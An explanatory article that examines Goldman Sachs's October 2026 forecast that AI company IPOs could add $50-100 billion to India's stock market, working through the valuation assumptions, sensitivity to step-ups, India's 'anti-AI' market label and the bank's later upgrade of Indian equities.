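# Goldman Sachs's 2026 forecast that AI listings could add $50 billion to $100 billion to India's stock market

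## What did Goldman Sachs forecast?

In October 2026 the American investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that privately owned Indian artificial intelligence (AI) companies could add $50 billion to $100 billion to the value of India's stock market within two to five years through initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. Goldman Sachs counts 84 such companies, calls them "Private AI Contenders" and values them at about $55 billion in total. It uses "AI" broadly to include suppliers of the power, data centres, chips and other infrastructure that AI runs on, which account for most of that value.

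The forecast comes from a Goldman Sachs research note dated 19 October 2026. The bank writes such notes for its clients, so the public knows this one through press reports, most of them published on 21 October. Free Press Journal's *AI IPO Boom Could Add $100 Billion To Indian Stock Market*, which relays a report in the newspaper Business Standard, gives the note's date and names the strategist Timothy Moe. *India's AI boom could add up to $100 billion in market value* (2026), a story from the news agency IANS, identifies Moe as the bank's co-head of Asia macro research and chief Asia-Pacific equity strategist.

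Rediff's *Indian AI Startups Could Add USD 100 Billion To Market Cap* (2026), an edited Press Trust of India (PTI) story, quotes Goldman Sachs's estimate of the "incremental market cap" that "could be added to India's listed AI complex". The estimate assumes that 25 to 50 per cent of about 70 of the more mature companies will list, at an average of four times their present valuation.

The note followed a sharp rise in private funding. Private equity firms, which buy stakes in companies that do not trade on an exchange, put $1.6 billion into Indian AI startups in 2024 and $5 billion in 2025, according to figures Rediff took from the note. AI's share of all private equity investment in India rose from 5 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2026. Goldman Sachs also cited Stanford University's AI Index, which ranks India among the top six countries for private AI funding and fourth for the number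 of newly funded AI companies. A wave of listings is plausible because private equity firms usually want to sell their stakes after some years, and an IPO is one of the main ways to do so. The funding is weaker evidence about the price, because the buyers in an IPO are different from the funds that invested earlier and may not share their enthusiasm.

### Valuation, market capitalisation and money raised

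A young company typically has a few owners: its founders, some employees and the funds that backed it. Their shares do not trade on an exchange, so outsiders cannot easily buy them. Once the company sells shares to the public in an IPO, anyone can trade them on the stock exchange, and the company is called "listed".

Goldman Sachs forecast that AI listings could add $50 billion to $100 billion in market capitalisation to India's stock market. Market capitalisation is the usual measure of what a listed company is worth, calculated by multiplying its share price by its number of shares. The market capitalisation of a whole market is the total for all the companies listed on it.

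An unlisted company has no daily share price, so investors estimate its worth from the last deal. If a fund bought a small stake in a hypothetical company at $2.50 a share in its most recent funding round, and the company has 100 million shares, its private valuation is $250 million. But the fund paid only for its own stake, and nobody has offered to buy the rest at $2.50. The price may also be out of date, since a company can go a year or two between rounds. Funds also often negotiate extra rights, such as getting their money back before other owners if the business fails. Those rights can make their shares worth more than ordinary shares, but the valuation applies the same price to both.

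Suppose the invented company now lists at $10 a share. Its market capitalisation is $1 billion, four times the private valuation. In the IPO, its owners sell 10 million shares, a tenth of the total, for $100 million. India's total market capitalisation still rises by the full $1 billion, because it includes the 90 million shares the owners kept.

So the market's value has risen by ten times what buyers paid for the shares. Not all of the $1 billion is new wealth, because the company was already worth $250 million on paper before it listed. The remaining $750 million depends on the new price holding. If the shares fall to $6 within a month, the addition to the market shrinks to $600 million, although the buyers still paid $100 million.

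In India, an IPO can have two parts. In a fresh issue, the company sells new shares and keeps the proceeds. In an offer for sale, founders, funds or other owners sell their existing shares, and the money goes to them. The invented company's IPO was purely an offer for sale, so the company received nothing.

Real IPOs often combine the two. Fractal Analytics, an Indian AI and data analytics company, opened its IPO on 9 February 2026 at a price of up to Rs 900 a share. Entrepreneur India's *Public Market Litmus Test* (2026) put the whole company's value at that top price at about Rs 15,500 crore ($1.7 billion; a crore is 10 million). It put the shares on offer at about Rs 2,834 crore ($314 million), of which roughly Rs 1,024 crore was new capital for Fractal. The shares on offer were therefore worth about 18 per cent of the company's value, and the new capital under 7 per cent (own calculation).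 Fractal would count for the full $1.7 billion in a forecast of the kind Goldman Sachs made.

Goldman Sachs was involved in Fractal's share sale. Goldman Sachs (2026) hosts the prospectus on its website, with a disclaimer in the name of its Indian securities arm, and Entrepreneur India lists the bank among the anchor investors, the institutions that commit money before the public sale opens. According to domain-b's *Goldman Sachs doubles down on India, climbs Wall Street rankings*, the bank helped sell more than $4 billion of Indian stock in 23 transactions in 2025. It therefore earns money from the kind of event it is forecasting. This is a good reason to check the forecast's assumptions against data from other sources, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

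The market as a whole also shows a gap between the value that listings add and the money they raise. More than 100 Indian companies raised a record $22 billion in IPOs in 2025, according to domain-b. Yadav reported in the Free Press Journal article *BSE Market Wealth Crosses Historic ₹500 Lakh Crore Milestone* that the year's 115 larger listings added nearly Rs 14 lakh crore (14 trillion rupees) of market capitalisation. That is about $145 billion at the exchange rate of October 2026, or between six and seven times the money raised. At the same ratio, AI listings that added $50 billion to $100 billion to the market would raise roughly $8 billion to $15 billion (own calculation). The ratio is rough because the two counts may not cover exactly the same companies and the rupee has weakened since 2025.

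### How large the sum is for India

India's stock market is usually measured by the combined value of all companies listed on BSE, formerly the Bombay Stock Exchange. That total was Rs 461.78 lakh crore on 21 October 2026, the day of the press reports, according to Business Today's *Rs 11 lakh crore investor wealth gone as market ends lower* (2026). The Hitavada's *Stock investors’ wealth drops by Rs 10 lakh cr as markets bleed* (2026) gave the total for 8 October as about Rs 461 lakh crore, or $4.76 trillion, which implies roughly 97 rupees to the dollar.

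In a market of that size, $50 billion is about 1 per cent and $100 billion about 2 per cent (own calculation). BSE companies were worth Rs 473 lakh crore on 16 October, the last close before the note, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Stock Market Fall* (2026), and Rs 502 lakh crore ($5.31 trillion) on 5 November, according to Yadav. The forecast stays between 0.9 and 2.1 per cent of the market throughout. The fastest case, $100 billion in two years, would enlarge the market by about 1 per cent a year, and the slowest, $50 billion in five years, by about 0.2 per cent a year.

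Ordinary price movements can change the market's value by similar amounts. Yadav reported in *Stock Market Crash Wipes Out Nearly ₹5 Lakh Crore* that falling share prices erased nearly Rs 5 lakh crore on 19 October, the date on the note. That one-day loss was about $50 billion, the low end of the forecast. Business Today put the loss over two trading sessions at Rs 11 lakh crore by the close on 21 October, or some $114 billion, which is above the high end. The market recovered all of that and a good deal more within about two weeks.

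Other new listings are a fairer comparison than a rally, because they add companies to the market, while a rally only reprices existing ones. In rupees, the forecast is between Rs 4.8 lakh crore and Rs 9.7 lakh crore. According to Yadav's figures, the 94 larger IPOs of 2024 added about Rs 12 lakh crore on their first days of trading, and the 107 of 2026 up to early November added more than Rs 25 lakh crore. Goldman Sachs's forecast is modest for the market as a whole, since AI listings would add less value over a period of up to five years than Indian IPOs of all kinds added in 2024 alone.

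The forecast $50 billion to $100 billion looks bigger beside India's "listed AI complex", the AI-related companies that investors can already buy, which is the part of the market Goldman Sachs was referring to. Business Today's *Waaree, Netweb, Tata Power, Sterlite Tech among 42 stocks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the bank had picked out 42 listed stocks as "AI enablers", including the power company Tata Power and the computer maker Netweb. IANS quoted Moe as saying that new listings could bring in "several under-represented segments of the AI value chain", so his claim is about the kinds of AI company an investor in India can buy as well as how much they are worth.

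### What the headlines left out

Several headlines gave only the larger number. The Free Press Journal's was "AI IPO Boom Could Add $100 Billion", and Rediff's was similar, although both articles state the full range. IANS wrote "up to $100 billion", which is accurate but still gives only the top figure. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that Goldman Sachs thought $100 billion more likely than $50 billion.

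Amar Ujala's *एआई आईपीओ* (2026), a Hindi newspaper article, was even less accurate. Its headline says $100 billion "will come into" the Indian stock market, which presents a possibility as a certainty and market capitalisation as cash. An inflow of $100 billion through IPOs would be more than four times the record sum that Indian companies raised in 2025. The forecast does not require nearly that much cash, just as the invented company could add $1 billion to the market while its new shareholders paid $100 million.

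The conditions behind the total got less attention than the total itself. Goldman Sachs assumed, rather than predicted, that a quarter to a half of the more mature companies will list at four times their present valuation, and calculated the total from there. The low end of the range corresponds to a quarter of them listing and the high end to half, with the same fourfold increase in value at both ends. The range therefore reflects uncertainty about how many companies will list, but not about the price they will get.

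The total could therefore fall outside the range of $50 billion to $100 billion. If companies listed at twice their private valuation instead of four times, both ends of the range would halve, to $25 billion and $50 billion. If fewer than a quarter of them listed, the total could fall below $50 billion even at the assumed price. It could also exceed $100 billion if more companies listed or buyers paid more. In the sentence PTI quoted, Goldman Sachs used the word "could" and attached no probability to any of these outcomes.

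## How is the figure calculated?

Goldman Sachs's estimate assumes that 25 to 50 per cent of about 70 mid-to-late-stage "Private AI Contenders" will list, at a weighted average of four times their earlier private valuations, according to a PTI report carried by Rediff. The 70 exclude the youngest 14 or so of the 84 companies.

The estimate then comes from a single multiplication:

value added to the market = current value of the pool × share that lists × step-up

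PTI's sentence gives the number of companies in the pool that could list but not their total value, so the value has to be inferred. All 84 companies are worth about $55 billion. If a quarter of that value lists at 4x, the market gains $55 billion, and if half does, it gains $110 billion. Both results are slightly above the published range. A pool of $50 billion gives $50 billion and $100 billion, which matches the range, so the 70 companies in the pool are probably worth about that much (own calculation).

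The 70 companies may be worth a little more than $50 billion, because that figure would leave $5 billion for the other 14, or about $360 million each, which is a lot for companies at an early stage. If the pool were $53 billion, the range would be $53 billion to $106 billion. Goldman Sachs could reasonably have rounded that down, since the sentence PTI quoted begins with "approximately". The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the other two inputs.

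The bank's breakdown by type of company fits this reconstruction. Suppliers of infrastructure, such as power and data centres, account for $35 billion of the current $55 billion, or 64 per cent. Free Press Journal reports that Goldman Sachs expects them to make up 66 per cent of potential AI listings, and IANS describes that 66 per cent as a share of value. Companies that apply AI make up 33 per cent of the current value and 31 per cent of the expected listings, while builders of AI models and tools make up 4 and 3 per cent. Because each group's share hardly changes, the bank seems to have used about the same listing rate and step-up for all three (own calculation). That would be a strong simplification, since supplying power and developing AI models are very different businesses.

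The inputs also imply about 18 to 35 listings, a quarter to a half of the 70 companies, at an average value of about $2.9 billion. The 70 companies are worth $50 billion in total today, or about $710 million each on average. Fractal's IPO valued it at $1.7 billion, and Inc42's *Indian Startup IPO Tracker* puts Aequs, another recently listed technology company, at Rs 8,316 crore, less than $1 billion. The forecast therefore requires at least 18 listings averaging about 1.7 times the size of Fractal's (own calculation).

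### How much depends on the step-up

The table shows how much value a $50 billion pool would add to the market under different assumptions (own calculation). Goldman Sachs's range is the last two figures in the right-hand column.

| Share of the pool that lists | Step-up of 1x | Step-up of 2x | Step-up of 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 25% | $12.5 billion | $25 billion | $50 billion |
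| 50% | $25 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |

If companies listed at their present private valuations, a step-up of 1x, a quarter to a half of the pool would add only $12.5 billion to $25 billion. The remaining $37.5 billion to $75 billion, three quarters of the forecast, is growth in value that has not happened yet.

Doubling the step-up has the same effect as doubling the share that lists. Listing half the pool at 2x adds $50 billion, as does listing a quarter at 4x. If both were low, with only a tenth of the pool listing at 2x, the market would gain $10 billion, a fifth of the low end of the forecast.

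Goldman Sachs varied the share that lists but held the step-up at 4x, treating the two as unrelated. They probably move together, because owners choose when to sell. When share prices are high, more companies list and buyers pay more for each. When prices fall, owners who can wait do so, and the rest accept less. This makes the extremes of the table, $5 billion and $100 billion, more likely than if the two inputs varied independently. But the strongest companies usually find it easiest to list, so if half the pool listed instead of a quarter, the additional companies might well be weaker and sell at lower multiples.

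### How fast the companies would have to grow

The forecast applies the same fourfold increase in value regardless of when a company lists during the period. To quadruple in value, a company has to grow by 100 per cent a year over two years, 59 per cent over three or 32 per cent over five (own calculation). A company that lists in 2028 therefore has to grow about three times as fast as one that lists in 2031.

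These rates are in dollars, while the companies will list in rupees. If the dollar rose 3 per cent a year against the rupee, then to quadruple in dollars over five years, a company would have to reach about 4.6 times its present rupee value, growing 36 per cent a year in rupees instead of 32.

The rates also assume that the $55 billion reflects what the companies are worth today, but private valuations can be old. PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report* counted 857 American unicorns, private companies worth at least $1 billion, at the end of 2025. Their valuations were more than two and a half years old on average. If the Indian valuations were equally old, the companies would have had two and a half more years to quadruple, and the necessary growth would fall to between 20 and 36 per cent a year (own calculation).

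An old valuation can also be too high. PitchBook, a company that sells data on private markets, warned that many of the American figures date from a time when money was easier to raise. A company that has lost value since its last funding round would have to more than quadruple in value to reach four times its old valuation.

The Indian valuations may well be more recent than the American ones. IANS reported from the note that the 84 companies have raised nearly 40 per cent of private AI funding in India since 2025, so some of them have been valued recently. But IANS's *India AI funding nearly doubles to record $1.6 billion in Jan-Sep* (2026) cites data from the research company Tracxn showing that Indian AI startups had 87 funding rounds in the first nine months of 2026, down from 149 a year earlier. The ten largest rounds brought in 90 per cent of the money, so many of the 84 could still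 have a valuation from 2024 or earlier.

Goldman Sachs may not have used valuations from the last funding round. Free Press Journal and IANS both refer to the companies' "current estimated worth", which could mean the price in the last round or an estimate of what the companies would fetch now. PitchBook (2025) estimates current value with a statistical model that starts from a company's last known valuation and predicts how fast it has grown since. If the $55 billion came from such a model, it would already include some growth that no investor has paid for, and the 4x would come on top of that growth.

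The extra rights that funds negotiate can also inflate the starting figure, as *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) points out, citing research by Gornall and Strebulaev. If these rights made the Indian companies' valuations 20 per cent too high, the companies would have to list at 4.8 times their true worth for the forecast to be right (own calculation).

### A share of companies or a share of value

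The $50 billion to $100 billion range is correct only if the companies that list hold 25 to 50 per cent of the pool's total value. Goldman Sachs's wording, 25 to 50 per cent "of the ~70" companies, seems to refer to the number of companies instead. The two percentages are the same when the companies that list are worth as much, on average, as those that stay private. They may be very different if the companies vary greatly in size.

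In an invented pool of ten companies worth $10 billion in total, one is worth $4 billion, another $2 billion, and the other eight $500 million each. Half of them list at a step-up of 4x. If all five are small companies, they are worth $2.5 billion today and add $10 billion to the market. If they are the five largest, they are worth $7.5 billion today and add $30 billion. The formula gives $20 billion in both cases, because it multiplies half of the pool's total value by 4.

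In this pool, the formula's $20 billion is the average over all possible choices of five companies, but no single choice adds that amount. Any five that include the largest company are worth at least $6 billion and add at least $24 billion, while any five without it are worth at most $4 billion and add at most $16 billion. The total therefore depends more on whether the largest company's owners decide to list it than on which of the other nine companies list.

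A pool of 70 companies would vary less than this, but it is probably very unequal too. *What Makes a Peer?* (2026), a paper on how to value private companies, calls their valuations "highly right-skewed", meaning that a few companies are very large and many are small. *The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined* (Buchanan, 2026) describes the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners' list of the world's 100 top private AI companies, on which 9 per cent of the companies held 55 per cent of the value. That list included OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is an extreme case. The Indian averages differ less, but still considerably. Goldman Sachs's 35 infrastructure suppliers are worth about $1 billion each, the 42 companies that apply AI about $430 million, and the seven builders of models and tools under $300 million (own calculation).

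This could push the result in either direction. Large companies are often mature enough to list, and if they list first, the forecast could be too low for a given number of IPOs. But they can also find it easier to raise money privately and may feel less need to list.

Unequal sizes also affect the step-up, because Goldman Sachs's 4x is a weighted average. The natural weights are the companies' current private valuations, since only those make the formula exact. Suppose the $4 billion company and two of the $500 million ones list. If the large company reaches 4.75 times its private valuation and the small ones list at exactly theirs, the three are worth $20 billion. That is four times their earlier $5 billion, even though two of the three companies have gained nothing.

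Even an unweighted average can be far from the typical case. PitchBook's *2021 Annual US VC Valuations Report* found that early-stage American startups' valuations rose 4.9-fold on average between funding rounds that year, while the median rise was 2.8-fold. A few very large increases pulled the average up. Goldman Sachs's forecast could likewise come true even if most of the companies fell well short of 4x, provided that some of the largest exceeded it.

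### How much of the growth is new money

A company also becomes more valuable when investors put cash into it. Investors call its valuation just before a funding round "pre-money" and its valuation just after "post-money". Preqin's *Calculating Company Valuations* gives the example of a company worth $2 million that receives $3.5 million from investors and is then worth $5.5 million. Its valuation has risen 2.75-fold, but the earlier owners' shares are worth no more than before, because the extra value is the cash the company received.

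The same thing happens on a much larger scale at OpenAI. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* breaks the company's headline valuation of $852 billion into a pre-money valuation of $730 billion and a funding round of $122 billion. The round raised the headline figure by 17 per cent without changing the share price (own calculation).

Analysts measure step-ups both with and without this cash. Mercer Capital's *MedTech & Devices* excludes it by comparing a company's post-money valuation in one round with its pre-money valuation in the next. In its example, a company goes from $25 million to $50 million, a step-up of 2x. Carta's *Seed to Series A Valuation Step-Up Is About 2.5x* includes the cash by comparing the post-money valuations of both rounds. If investors put $10 million into Mercer Capital's example company in the later round, its post-money valuation would be $60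 million and its step-up on Carta's measure would be 2.4x.

Press accounts do not make clear which measure Goldman Sachs used, but market capitalisation includes any cash a company has raised, so the total should include new money. A rough calculation shows how much of the growth this money could explain. By Goldman Sachs's count, private equity firms put $5 billion into Indian AI startups in 2025. If the 84 companies keep taking 40 per cent of that amount each year, they will raise $2 billion a year, or $4 billion to $10 billion over two to five years. If the money were spread in proportion to value, a quarter of the pool would receive $1 billion to $2.5 billion. The companies would raise more in their IPOs. New capital was just under 7 per cent of Fractal's value, and the same proportion of $50 billion is about $3.3 billion.

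At the low end of the forecast, the combined value of the listing companies rises by $37.5 billion, from $12.5 billion to $50 billion. New money of $4.3 billion to $5.8 billion would account for 11 to 15 per cent of that rise. Even if the companies that list received the entire $10 billion of private money, that would account for only about a third (own calculation). Most of the growth therefore has to come from investors paying more for what the companies already own and do.

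This calculation depends on Goldman Sachs's count of private investment, which is much larger than Tracxn's. Tracxn found that Indian AI startups raised $822 million in the first nine months of 2025 and $1.6 billion in the same period of 2026. Only $280 million of the 2026 total went to late-stage companies, the ones nearest to an IPO. Part of the gap probably comes from Goldman Sachs's broad definition of AI. Tracxn evidently does not count Fractal as an AI company, since it recorded no AI IPOs in those nine months of 2026, although Fractal's share sale opened in February. If Tracxn's narrower count is the better guide to the 84, new money would explain even less of the growth.

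### The date at which the value counts

Goldman Sachs wrote that the companies will "list at" 4x their private valuations, which suggests the price that buyers pay in the IPO. But a company has a market capitalisation only once its shares trade, and the price can change a lot on the first day. If the price rose by a quarter that day, the companies would be worth five times their private valuations and the forecast range would become $62.5 billion to $125 billion, while a fall of a quarter would make it $37.5 billion to $75 billion (own calculation).

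The 4x could also refer to the value after the first day's trading. If the shares rose by a quarter that day, the companies would have sold them in the IPO at only 3.2 times their private valuations. The first-day gain would go to the IPO buyers rather than the owners who sold to them.

A company that lists early could trade for years before the forecast period ends in 2031. If a company added $3 billion to the market in 2028 and was worth $1 billion in 2031, it would count for $3 billion in a sum of listing values but $1 billion in a measurement of the market in 2031. The bank's 2021 forecast avoided this ambiguity by giving a total for the whole market, which Goldman Sachs' *Indian equities* puts at more than $5 trillion by 2024.

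## How much AI can investors already buy on India's stock market?

Funds that track India's main share index, the Nifty 50, give investors very little exposure to AI. The index follows 50 of the largest companies on the National Stock Exchange. Banks and other financial companies made up 36 per cent of it at the end of August 2026, according to Business Standard's *India's 'anti-AI' tag challenged as 42 AI enablers surge 60%* (2026). Oil and gas companies made up 9.5 per cent and information technology (IT) companies about 8.5 per cent.

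Investors can find more AI among smaller listed companies, such as those that supply data centres with power and equipment. Goldman Sachs named 42 such "AI enablers" in September 2026. Few Indian companies publish how much of their revenue comes from AI, so the total available to investors is hard to measure.

### Why investors called India an "anti-AI" market

Business Standard wrote that India's market had suffered for being an "anti-AI" trade, meaning one that tends to do badly when AI stocks do well. The market gained less than 2 per cent in the 20 months to the end of August 2026, while AI stocks boomed elsewhere. Business Today's *Goldman Sachs pushes back on 'short AI' India narrative, says report* (2026) uses a similar label, "short AI", where to "short" something is to bet that its price will fall.

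Business Today's *India vs Taiwan, South Korea* (2026) reported that foreign money was flowing into South Korea and Taiwan in the summer of 2026 while investors withdrew from India funds. The largest companies in those two markets include Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which The Business Times' *AI rout after US midterms hits Asia hard* (2026) calls critical suppliers to the global AI build-out. India has no listed chipmaker of that kind.

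The shift shows up in the MSCI Emerging Markets Index, which many international funds use as a benchmark. India's weight in the index fell from a record 19.99 per cent in July 2024 to below 11 per cent at the end of May 2026, according to Spiro's *Is investors' love affair with India ending?* (2026). Taiwan and South Korea also overtook India in total market value.

Spiro attributes the fall in India's weight to both AI and the 50 per cent tariff that the United States put on Indian goods in August 2025, which hurt the outlook for exports and foreign investment. The fall also looks larger because it is measured from a record high, after investors had bought heavily into India between 2022 and 2024.

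AI threatens part of the income of the IT companies in the Nifty 50, so they are not a clear exception to the "anti-AI" label. They have traditionally written and maintained software for corporate clients, charging largely for their employees' time. If AI lets fewer people do the same work, clients can ask to pay less. Business Standard cites a July note from the rating agency Crisil, which found that AI was increasing pressure on prices, leading clients to renegotiate contracts, and slowing projects.

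IT companies can also earn money by installing AI systems for clients, so the net effect is uncertain. In November 2026, Goldman Sachs was pessimistic about Indian IT relative to other sectors and advised clients to hold less of it than the index does (Wadhwa, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Upgrades India to Overweight, Nifty Target 28,500 by 2027-End*).

### Goldman Sachs's 42 AI enablers

Goldman Sachs disputed the "anti-AI" label in a report that the Indian press covered on 18 September 2026, a month before the bank's IPO forecast. The 42 stocks it classed as AI enablers had risen 60 per cent since the start of the year, while the Nifty 50 had fallen 12 per cent. According to Business Standard, the bank wrote that this gap "challenges the view that India offers limited AI exposure".

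The bank divided the 42 into three layers (power, data centres and semiconductors), each of which had gained between 40 and 80 per cent. It then split these into nine smaller groups. All nine had beaten MSCI India, a broader index than the Nifty 50, but only six had risen by more than 20 per cent, so the rally was less even across the groups than across the layers.

The companies include the electricity producers Tata Power and Adani Green Energy, the electrical equipment makers ABB India and Siemens, the cable maker Polycab and the computer maker Netweb. Others assemble and test chips that other companies design and manufacture. Business Standard says the companies in the group have visible project pipelines, capital commitments and partnerships in the AI supply chain.

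Goldman Sachs had little financial data to help it identify AI-related companies. According to Business Today, the bank's view was that Indian companies still disclose few figures on AI revenue and investment, and that the text of calls in which executives discuss results with analysts was more revealing. An executive's mention of growing demand from data centres is a useful clue, but an investor can't tell from it whether data centres bring in 5 per cent or 50 per cent of sales.

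### Where the 53 per cent return came from

Goldman Sachs also calculated that the enablers had returned 53 per cent since 2025. It attributed 65 percentage points of that to earnings growth and minus 12 points to lower valuations. The split rests on a simple identity:

share price = earnings per share × price-earnings ratio

The price-earnings ratio is what investors pay for each rupee of annual profit. Suppose a company earns Rs 10 a share and investors pay 30 times that, or Rs 300. If earnings rise 65 per cent to Rs 16.50 and the ratio stays at 30, the price also rises 65 per cent, to Rs 495. If the price rises only 53 per cent, to Rs 459, investors are paying about 27.8 times earnings, so the ratio has fallen by about 7 per cent (own calculation).

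Goldman Sachs concluded that profits, not speculation, had driven the rally. That is a fair reading of the whole period, because the shares were cheaper relative to earnings at the end than at the start, but it is less convincing for 2026 alone. If the group gained 60 per cent in 2026 but only 53 per cent since the start of 2025, it must have lost about 4 per cent in 2025, so all of the gain came in 2026 (own calculation, assuming both figures use the same stocks, weights and currency).

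Earnings probably didn't follow that pattern. If they had grown at a steady pace, they would have risen by about 23 per cent in 2026 up to mid-September, and the price-earnings ratio would have had to rise by about 30 per cent to produce the rest of the rally. The ratio would have fallen by nearly 30 per cent the year before, so the two changes largely cancel out in the two-year total. On that assumption, more than half of the 2026 rally came from investors paying more for each rupee of profit (own calculation). Goldman Sachs's explanation would hold for 2026 only if nearly all the earnings growth came in that year.

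It's unclear from press accounts of the report which earnings the bank used. Strategists often divide the price by the profit that analysts expect over the next 12 months. If the bank did the same, part of the 65 points would reflect optimism about data centre orders that the companies have yet to deliver.

A gain of 53 per cent in about 20 months is roughly 28 per cent a year. By comparison, the private companies in the IPO forecast would need to grow at least 32 per cent a year in dollars to quadruple in value within five years. They would have to grow faster than what Business Standard calls the best-performing part of the listed market. At the enablers' pace in 2026 alone, the private companies would quadruple in value in about two years (own calculation).

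### How much of the group's business is AI

Goldman Sachs published its list in September 2026, when it already knew which shares had risen. Even an analyst who ignores share prices can end up choosing past winners, because the events that qualify a company for the list can also raise its share price. A company that has just won a large data centre order has a visible pipeline, and its managers will talk about AI on their calls, but the order has probably already lifted its shares. A company that missed out on such an order would be less likely to make the list. The 60 per cent gain therefore overstates what an investor who set out in January to buy Indian AI suppliers could have earned. The performance of the 42 companies after September is a better test.

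Most of the companies on the list also have other customers. Tata Power supplies homes and factories, and Polycab's cables go into ordinary buildings. Bharti Airtel is mainly a mobile phone operator, and the engineering group L&T builds roads, railways and factories. Business Standard reported that shares of ACME Solar, also on the list, doubled in eight months. Data centres may be only part of the reason, because India's demand for electricity would be growing even without AI.

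Some investors choose these companies because few listed ones offer more direct exposure to AI. ThePrint's *A new investment opportunity* reported in March 2026 that investors looking for AI exposure in India were turning to equipment makers and power generators. PL (2026), an Indian brokerage, wrote that India might not yet have listed companies similar to two fast-growing American suppliers, Credo, which makes networking products, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling systems for data centres. It expected such companies to emerge as $200 billion of AI investment arrived over two years.

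The AI enablers are hard to buy through an index fund as well. According to Business Standard, most are small or medium-sized companies. The usual indices weight companies by market capitalisation, so a small company barely moves them even if its share price doubles. Large companies such as Bharti Airtel and L&T carry more weight, but AI is a small part of their business. An investor who wants concentrated exposure to AI has to choose individual smaller stocks, which are harder to sell quickly in large amounts and tend to have bigger price swings.

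Goldman Sachs showed that some Indian companies have probably profited from the AI boom, which refutes the idea that the country has no AI stocks. But the "anti-AI" label mostly describes the market as a whole, so it can still hold even if 42 mainly smaller companies rise by 60 per cent. Sunil Koul, the bank's global emerging markets equity strategist, made the same point in December 2026, saying of the AI beneficiaries that "there are not a lot of them in India" (IANS, *AI boom in India to benefit power equipment, data centre*, 2026).

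### What new listings would add

IANS quoted Moe's view that listings could fill gaps in the AI market, but the bank's breakdown suggests that they would mainly add more infrastructure suppliers. If these suppliers account for 66 per cent of the value, as Free Press Journal reported, they would add $33 billion to $66 billion. Companies that apply AI would add about $16 billion to $31 billion, and builders of models and tools $1.5 billion to $3 billion (own calculation).

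The private infrastructure group includes chip designers and quantum computing companies, which would be new to the market, since the three layers of the listed group seem to include neither. It also includes power and data centre companies, but investors can already buy 42 stocks of roughly that kind.

The private companies that apply AI would do more to change what investors can buy. They work in areas such as healthcare, finance, robotics and cybersecurity, and, unlike a cable maker, many sell software or services to customers who want AI. There are 42 of them, separate from the 42 listed enablers. Fractal, the data analytics company that listed in February, is an early example of such a listing.

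Even at the top of the forecast, builders of AI models and tools would together be worth $3 billion, less than twice Fractal's value at its IPO. They would still make up under 0.1 per cent of India's market, so investors who want to own a leading developer of AI models would still have to look abroad.

The listings would barely change the Nifty 50 either, because the new companies, worth about $2.9 billion on average, would be far too small to join an index of India's largest companies. Savers in a Nifty fund would therefore see little difference, though fund managers who pick their own stocks would have more AI companies to choose from.

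### Why Goldman Sachs upgraded India in November

India's lack of AI stocks became an advantage within weeks of the IPO forecast. After the American midterm elections on 3 November 2026, investors sold AI stocks because they expected stricter scrutiny of the industry and doubted that its spending on computing would pay off, according to The Business Times. Bloomberg's *India to Benefit From Unwinding of AI Trade* (2026) reported that by 16 November MSCI India had risen 11 per cent from its October low and gained more than $400 billion in value. India's chief economic adviser, V Anantha Nageswaran, told Bloomberg that the country's status as a "non-AI play" was attracting foreign investors.

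In a few weeks, the rally therefore added more than four times the maximum value that Goldman Sachs expects AI listings to add in up to five years. Cheaper oil also contributed, because India imports much of its energy. Brent crude fell from $110 a barrel in mid-October to about $92 on 23 November, according to IANS's *India emerges as main beneficiary of market rotation away from AI-themed stock* (2026), which also noted doubts about how long the shift would last.

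In mid-November Goldman Sachs raised its rating of Indian shares to "overweight", advising clients to hold more of them than the regional index does. Wadhwa reported that the bank lowered Taiwan to "market weight", the same share as in the index, to balance its exposure to AI hardware. Free Press Journal's *Goldman Sachs Upgrades India To 'Overweight', Raises Nifty 50 Target To 28,500* lists the bank's other reasons, including strong domestic demand, low foreign ownership and the fastest profit growth in two years, at 16 per cent excluding commodity companies.

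Goldman Sachs expects the Nifty 50 to reach 28,500 by the end of 2027. A year earlier it had predicted a 14 per cent rise to 29,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *Goldman Sachs' big India bet* (2025). But in November 2026 the index was still at roughly 25,000, almost unchanged over the year, judging by Koul's remark in Business Today's *Nifty at 28,500 by 2027?* (2026) that the new target left room for a gain in the low teens (own calculation).

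Koul explained the upgrade to IANS on 5 December. He said global spending on AI infrastructure would grow more slowly in 2027, and profit growth at AI companies in Taiwan and South Korea would slow from very high levels. He therefore thought investors should balance AI with other investments. "We have upgraded India as a balancing factor for our AI views," he said.

This is a problem for an IPO forecast that gets two thirds of its value from AI infrastructure. Share prices can fall when spending growth slows, even if spending keeps rising. Suppose spending rises from $100 billion to $150 billion in one year, and investors expect another 50 per cent rise, to $225 billion, the next. If it reaches only $180 billion, suppliers still sell more than before, but their shares are likely to fall because investors had paid for faster growth. Private suppliers that wanted to list would then have to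 accept lower prices too. If infrastructure companies listed at twice their private valuations instead of four times, and the others still listed at four times, the forecast would drop from $50–100 billion to about $34–67 billion (own calculation).

The two views don't directly contradict each other, since the upgrade covers roughly the next year and the IPO forecast runs for up to five years. Koul also expects India's power equipment makers, data centre operators and chip testers to keep doing well over the medium term. In IANS's *Indian equities set for strong FY27 on robust economic growth, earnings* (2026), he called financial companies one of the bank's strongest convictions but also recommended industrial companies and utilities, the sectors that contain many of the 42 enablers.

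India could also keep adding data centres while global spending slows, since it is at an earlier stage of building them. But much of the money comes from Google and other American technology companies, ThePrint reported, and they could cut their Indian projects along with the rest. Suppliers with many other customers would suffer least from an AI slump. Tata Power, for example, can sell its electricity elsewhere if a data centre is delayed, though its broad customer base also makes it a diluted AI investment.

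A rising Indian market is weak evidence that the AI listings will succeed. Indian shares rose in November 2026 because investors wanted to own less AI, and those investors are unlikely to be eager to buy into an Indian AI company's IPO.

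## Which companies are counted, and what makes them AI companies?

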